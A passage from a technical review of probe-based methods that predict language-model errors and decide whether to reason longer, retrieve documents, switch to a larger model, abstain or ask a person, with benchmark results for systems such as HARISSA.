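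Waiting for the full answer takes much longer than reading the prompt. Qwen took 9.8 seconds to answer a MedQA question without extended reasoning, but only 0.08 seconds to process the prompt. A probe that reads the start of the response is a compromise, though the model may already have settled on an answer. In Kirin's test of the first 48 tokens of reasoning, 118 of 530 attempts had stated an answer by then.

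HARISSA uses both probes to decide how much computation to spend on a question. It orders the available ways of answering from cheapest to most expensive and works through them as follows:

1. If the prompt probe gives the cheapest method too low a chance of success, skip it without generating anything.
2. Otherwise, generate an answer and keep it if the answer probe's score is high enough.
3. If not, try the next method in the same way.
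4. The last method always generates an answer. If its score is too low, pass the question to a person.

The researchers chose the thresholds on a separate development set to minimise a total cost:

cost = share of wrong answers + λ × average time + μ × share of questions passed to a person

Here λ is the number of wrong answers considered as bad as one second of delay, and μ is the number considered as bad as asking a person for help once. For a single model, the researchers treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10 seconds per question, so λ was 0.001. For a server with four sizes of Qwen, they treated a point as worth half a second.

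The single model could answer directly or reason first. On the server, the options were models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all answering directly. FrugalGPT is an earlier system that always starts with the cheapest option and uses a separate text classifier to score each answer. The table gives accuracy and average time with every question answered:

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
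|---|---|---|---|
| Single 4B model, always direct | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 82.2%, 5.7 s |
| Single 4B model, always reasoning | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s |
| Single 4B model, HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |
| Server, 4B model only | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.1%, 7.8 s | 82.8%, 5.7 s |
| Server, 27B model only | 88.4%, 29.9 s | 74.7%, 22.9 s | 93.3%, 15.2 s |
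| Server, FrugalGPT | 69.4%, 11.4 s | 59.7%, 9.9 s | 71.4%, 6.8 s |
| Server, HARISSA | 81.8%, 11.6 s | 60.2%, 7.1 s | 91.3%, 8.1 s |

With a single model, HARISSA kept most of the benefit of reasoning and was 1.7 to 3.8 times faster than reasoning every time. But the prompt probe did not contribute to this result. The best skip threshold on the development set was zero, so the system always wrote a direct answer and then used the answer probe to check it. When the researchers removed the answer check and relied on the prompt probe, MedQA accuracy was 85.2% and the average time rose to 55.1 seconds.

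The prompt probe was more useful on the server, where it skipped the smallest model on most questions. Without the probe, MedQA accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.5% and the average time rose slightly. HARISSA's large lead over FrugalGPT comes partly from avoiding the smallest model, which gets fewer than half of the MedQA questions right. Compared with always using the 4B model, HARISSA scored 3 points higher on MedQA and 8.5 points higher on BBH while taking about 2 seconds longer, but it scored 2.9 points lower on MedMCQA. A developer might therefore do nearly as well on the medical questions by removing the smallest model.

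The time the system saves also depends on the model. With Cogito v1 8B, HARISSA selected reasoning for every MedQA question and saved no time. All timings come from a data-centre graphics processor, so they do not show how fast the system would be on a phone.

### Choosing a response

A response that supplies missing knowledge may do nothing about context override:

| Response | If knowledge is missing | If the model is about to override the prompt |
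|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a document | Can supply the fact | Adds little, because the prompt already states the fact |
| Reason for longer | Helps only if the model encodes the fact after all | May help if the model rereads the passage |
| Use a larger model | The larger model may know the fact | Uncertain, since larger models often rely more on memory |
| Abstain | Avoids a wrong answer | Withholds an answer that the prompt contains |
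| Restate the passage | Nothing to restate | Addresses the cause directly |
| Ask a person | Works if the person knows or can find out | The person can judge which source to trust |

A correctness probe does not distinguish missing knowledge from overridden knowledge. If it predicts a wrong answer and the prompt contains no documents, it is sensible to retrieve some. If the prompt already contains a relevant document, the system also needs a source probe to predict whether the model will ignore it.

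### Retrieving documents

Retrieving documents for every question can lower a model's accuracy. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but lowered it from 63.6% to 61.0% on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most questions.

Sun and colleagues used a probe at the last prompt token to decide when to call a tool. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. Their software began the model's reply with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool if the predicted risk was above a threshold, or that it could solve the task directly if not. The model then continued the reply.

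Across six Qwen3 and Llama models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, and the method cut tool calls by 38% while lowering accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. It mostly prevented unnecessary calls, because the models overused their tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. The Llama models only partly followed the added sentence until the researchers forced the reply format.

These AUROCs may overstate how well the probes detect missing knowledge. The hard factual tasks ask about fictional entities and invented events, which a probe could recognise from unfamiliar names. On Search-o1, a benchmark of more realistic searches, the method still cut search calls by up to 56% without reducing accuracy.

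Wu and colleagues had more modest results with real entities. They trained small neural networks on the final-layer hidden states of six open models to predict which entities a model would describe poorly without a search. They then compared searching for the entities with the highest predicted risk against an easily beaten baseline, which kept the first searches the model requested. When searches were allowed for 40% of the entities, using the predictions raised the average factuality score of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model from 0.74 to 0.78, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 either way. When the limit was 20%, using the predictions lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.68 to 0.66.

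They also tried to predict whether a search would improve the answer, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Whether a search helps depends on what the search engine returns, which a hidden state cannot show even when it shows that the model needs outside information.

Baek and colleagues use probes to decide whether to search after the model has drafted an answer. The probes read hidden states averaged over the draft reasoning and answer, and can call for another search after the first. For Gemma-2B, average accuracy on five question sets was 29.2% without retrieval, 27.4% with one search for every question and 35.8% with the probes. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 24.4%, 32.4% and 34.7%. The method roughly halved the number of searches, but the model has to generate a draft answer even when a search turns out to be needed.

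A model can also learn to decide for itself whether to retrieve. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) trains a model to output one special token to retrieve and another to answer. The hidden states at the last prompt token form distinct clusters for the two decisions. With this approach, the developer doesn't need a separate probe but has to train the model.

### Using a larger model or more reasoning

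To send each question to one of several models, the system in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* picks the model with the highest value of:

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save money. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the system matched the best model's accuracy of 93.3% and cut the cost from $1.75 to $1.15. On the easier GSM8K problems, it chose a small mathematics model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. Each model needs its own probe and has to process the prompt before the system can compare the models.

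Better predictions could improve such systems further. In the HARISSA experiments, at least one of the four models was right on 95.3% of MedQA questions. Running all four and keeping the answer with the highest probe score gave only 89.7% accuracy, barely above the largest model alone, and took 66 seconds per question. Calibrating each probe within one model did not make its scores reliable for choosing between models.

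Detecting a likely error does not ensure that more reasoning will correct it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu paused models while they solved mathematics problems and had them ask a question about their own partial solution. A probe then predicted whether the attempt would succeed. If the predicted chance was low, the same model usually answered the question and rewrote the doubtful step. Of the attempts selected by the probe and a second model that scores reasoning steps, 51% were wrong, compared with 21% when the researchers intervened on nearly all attempts.

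But the rewriting raised accuracy in the selected group by only 0.22 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points when the model had previously given the same wrong answer five times out of five, but fell by 13.8 points when it had given the right answer all five times, which was far more common. The threshold for rewriting should be high because the chance of spoiling a right answer is substantial.

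### Abstaining or asking a person

Abstaining prevents wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. With the detector that catches 70% of errors, abstaining after every warning on 1,000 questions at a 10% error rate would withhold 180 correct answers and leave 750 answers, 30 of them wrong.

Passing those questions to a person means they can still be answered, but someone has to be available. With a single model, HARISSA withheld answers to 8.7% of MedQA questions and reduced wrong answers from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions, so just over half of the withheld answers were wrong. On MedMCQA, it withheld answers to 23.7% of questions and reduced wrong answers from 31.5% to 17.4%.

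The server version of HARISSA sent no questions from either medical test to a person, although 18.2% of its MedQA answers and 39.8% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. HARISSA uses the same threshold to accept an answer from a smaller model and to decide whether a person should see it. It therefore treats any answer it accepts from a smaller model as safe, and only answers from the largest model can go to a person. The medical questions almost never reached the largest model. A system that must limit wrong answers needs a separate threshold for involving a person.

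These decisions used the answer probe. With the weaker prompt probe, the system would have to pass on more questions to catch the same number of errors, but users wouldn't have to wait for an answer that the system then withholds.

### Restating a passage that the model may ignore

If a source probe predicts an override, the system can repeat the passage next to the question and tell the model to answer only from it. A developer with access to the hidden states could instead use SpARE to steer the model towards the passage. Both methods worked in the experiments by Jeripity Venkata and by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, but neither experiment used a detector to decide when to intervene.

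A detector would add little if every document were trustworthy, because the instruction could then go into every prompt. It is more useful when some documents are unreliable. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) argues that a model should rely on its own knowledge when that is correct and the retrieved text is not. A source probe cannot show which is correct, so the system could check a second document or show the user both answers before forcing the model to follow the passage.
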